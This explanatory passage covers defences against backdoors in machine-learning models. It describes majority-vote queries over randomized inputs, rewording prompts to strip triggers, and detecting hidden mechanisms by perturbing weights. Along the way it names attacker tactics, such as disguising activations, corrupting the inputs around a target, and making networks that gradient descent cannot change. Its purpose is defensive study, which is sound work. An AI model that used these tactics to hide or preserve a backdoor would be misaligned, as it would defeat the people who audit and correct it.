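A defender can sometimes make a backdoor harmless without knowing whether it exists. Vafa's 2026 lecture *Backdoors in ML* gives the example of a calculator that is wrong on a few secret sums. To compute 595 + 1,431 safely, the defender picks a random number r, asks the calculator for (595 + r) + (1,431 − r), and repeats this with new values of r. These randomized questions rarely hit a secret sum, so the most common answer is almost certainly right.

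In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) turn this into a method for machine-learning models. In their version of the calculator, the program is wrong on a random 15% of inputs and each round uses it three times, so a round fails at most 45% of the time. Because that is less than half, a majority vote over many rounds gives the right answer. They prove similar guarantees for models whose correct answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or certain functions of yes/no inputs, such as shallow decision trees. The defender doesn't need access to the weights. She has to make assumptions about the true answers, but she can directly check anything she assumes about the model.

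Language has no known structure that would let someone work out the right response to a prompt by combining a model's responses to random, unrelated prompts. A service could have another model reword each prompt, which would probably delete a trigger that is a random 32-character string but keep one based on the prompt's subject.

Rewording resembles randomised smoothing, which averages a model's answers over inputs close to the one received. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues explain that smoothing fails against a malicious editor because the editor can corrupt all the inputs around a target while hardly changing the model's average accuracy. Their method avoids this because each of its queries to the model, taken alone, looks like an ordinary random input.

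Further training can't be relied on to remove a hidden change either. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size that computes the same function but doesn't change under gradient descent, the standard training method.

### Looking for unusual processing in use

A service that can't remove a trigger may still notice when the model processes a prompt unusually. Many detectors compare the model's internal activations with those for normal prompts, but attackers have learned to make the two sets of activations look alike. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) uses the weights instead. The method makes many small random changes to the weights and measures how each one affects the model's loss on its own response and on a set of trusted examples. These losses tend to rise and fall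 together if the response comes from the same internal mechanisms as the trusted examples, and are less correlated if it depends on a hidden mechanism.

The method scored 0.93 on a measure of detection quality across a standard set of backdoored image classifiers, covering seven attacks and four datasets. The next best method scored 0.83. On language models, it consistently scored at least 0.98, where the score is the probability that a random triggered prompt looks more suspicious than a random normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The method also worked on models trained to disguise their activations.

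Researchers had planted these backdoors, and Christiano and colleagues' theorem about circuits implies that no efficient detector can catch every possible backdoor. False alarms are another problem. If the detector flags 1% of normal prompts, a service that receives 10 million a day would get 100,000 false alarms, perhaps for a handful of real triggers. People couldn't review them all, but the service could answer flagged prompts with the original model, if it trusts that model and the edit was only meant to reduce running costs.
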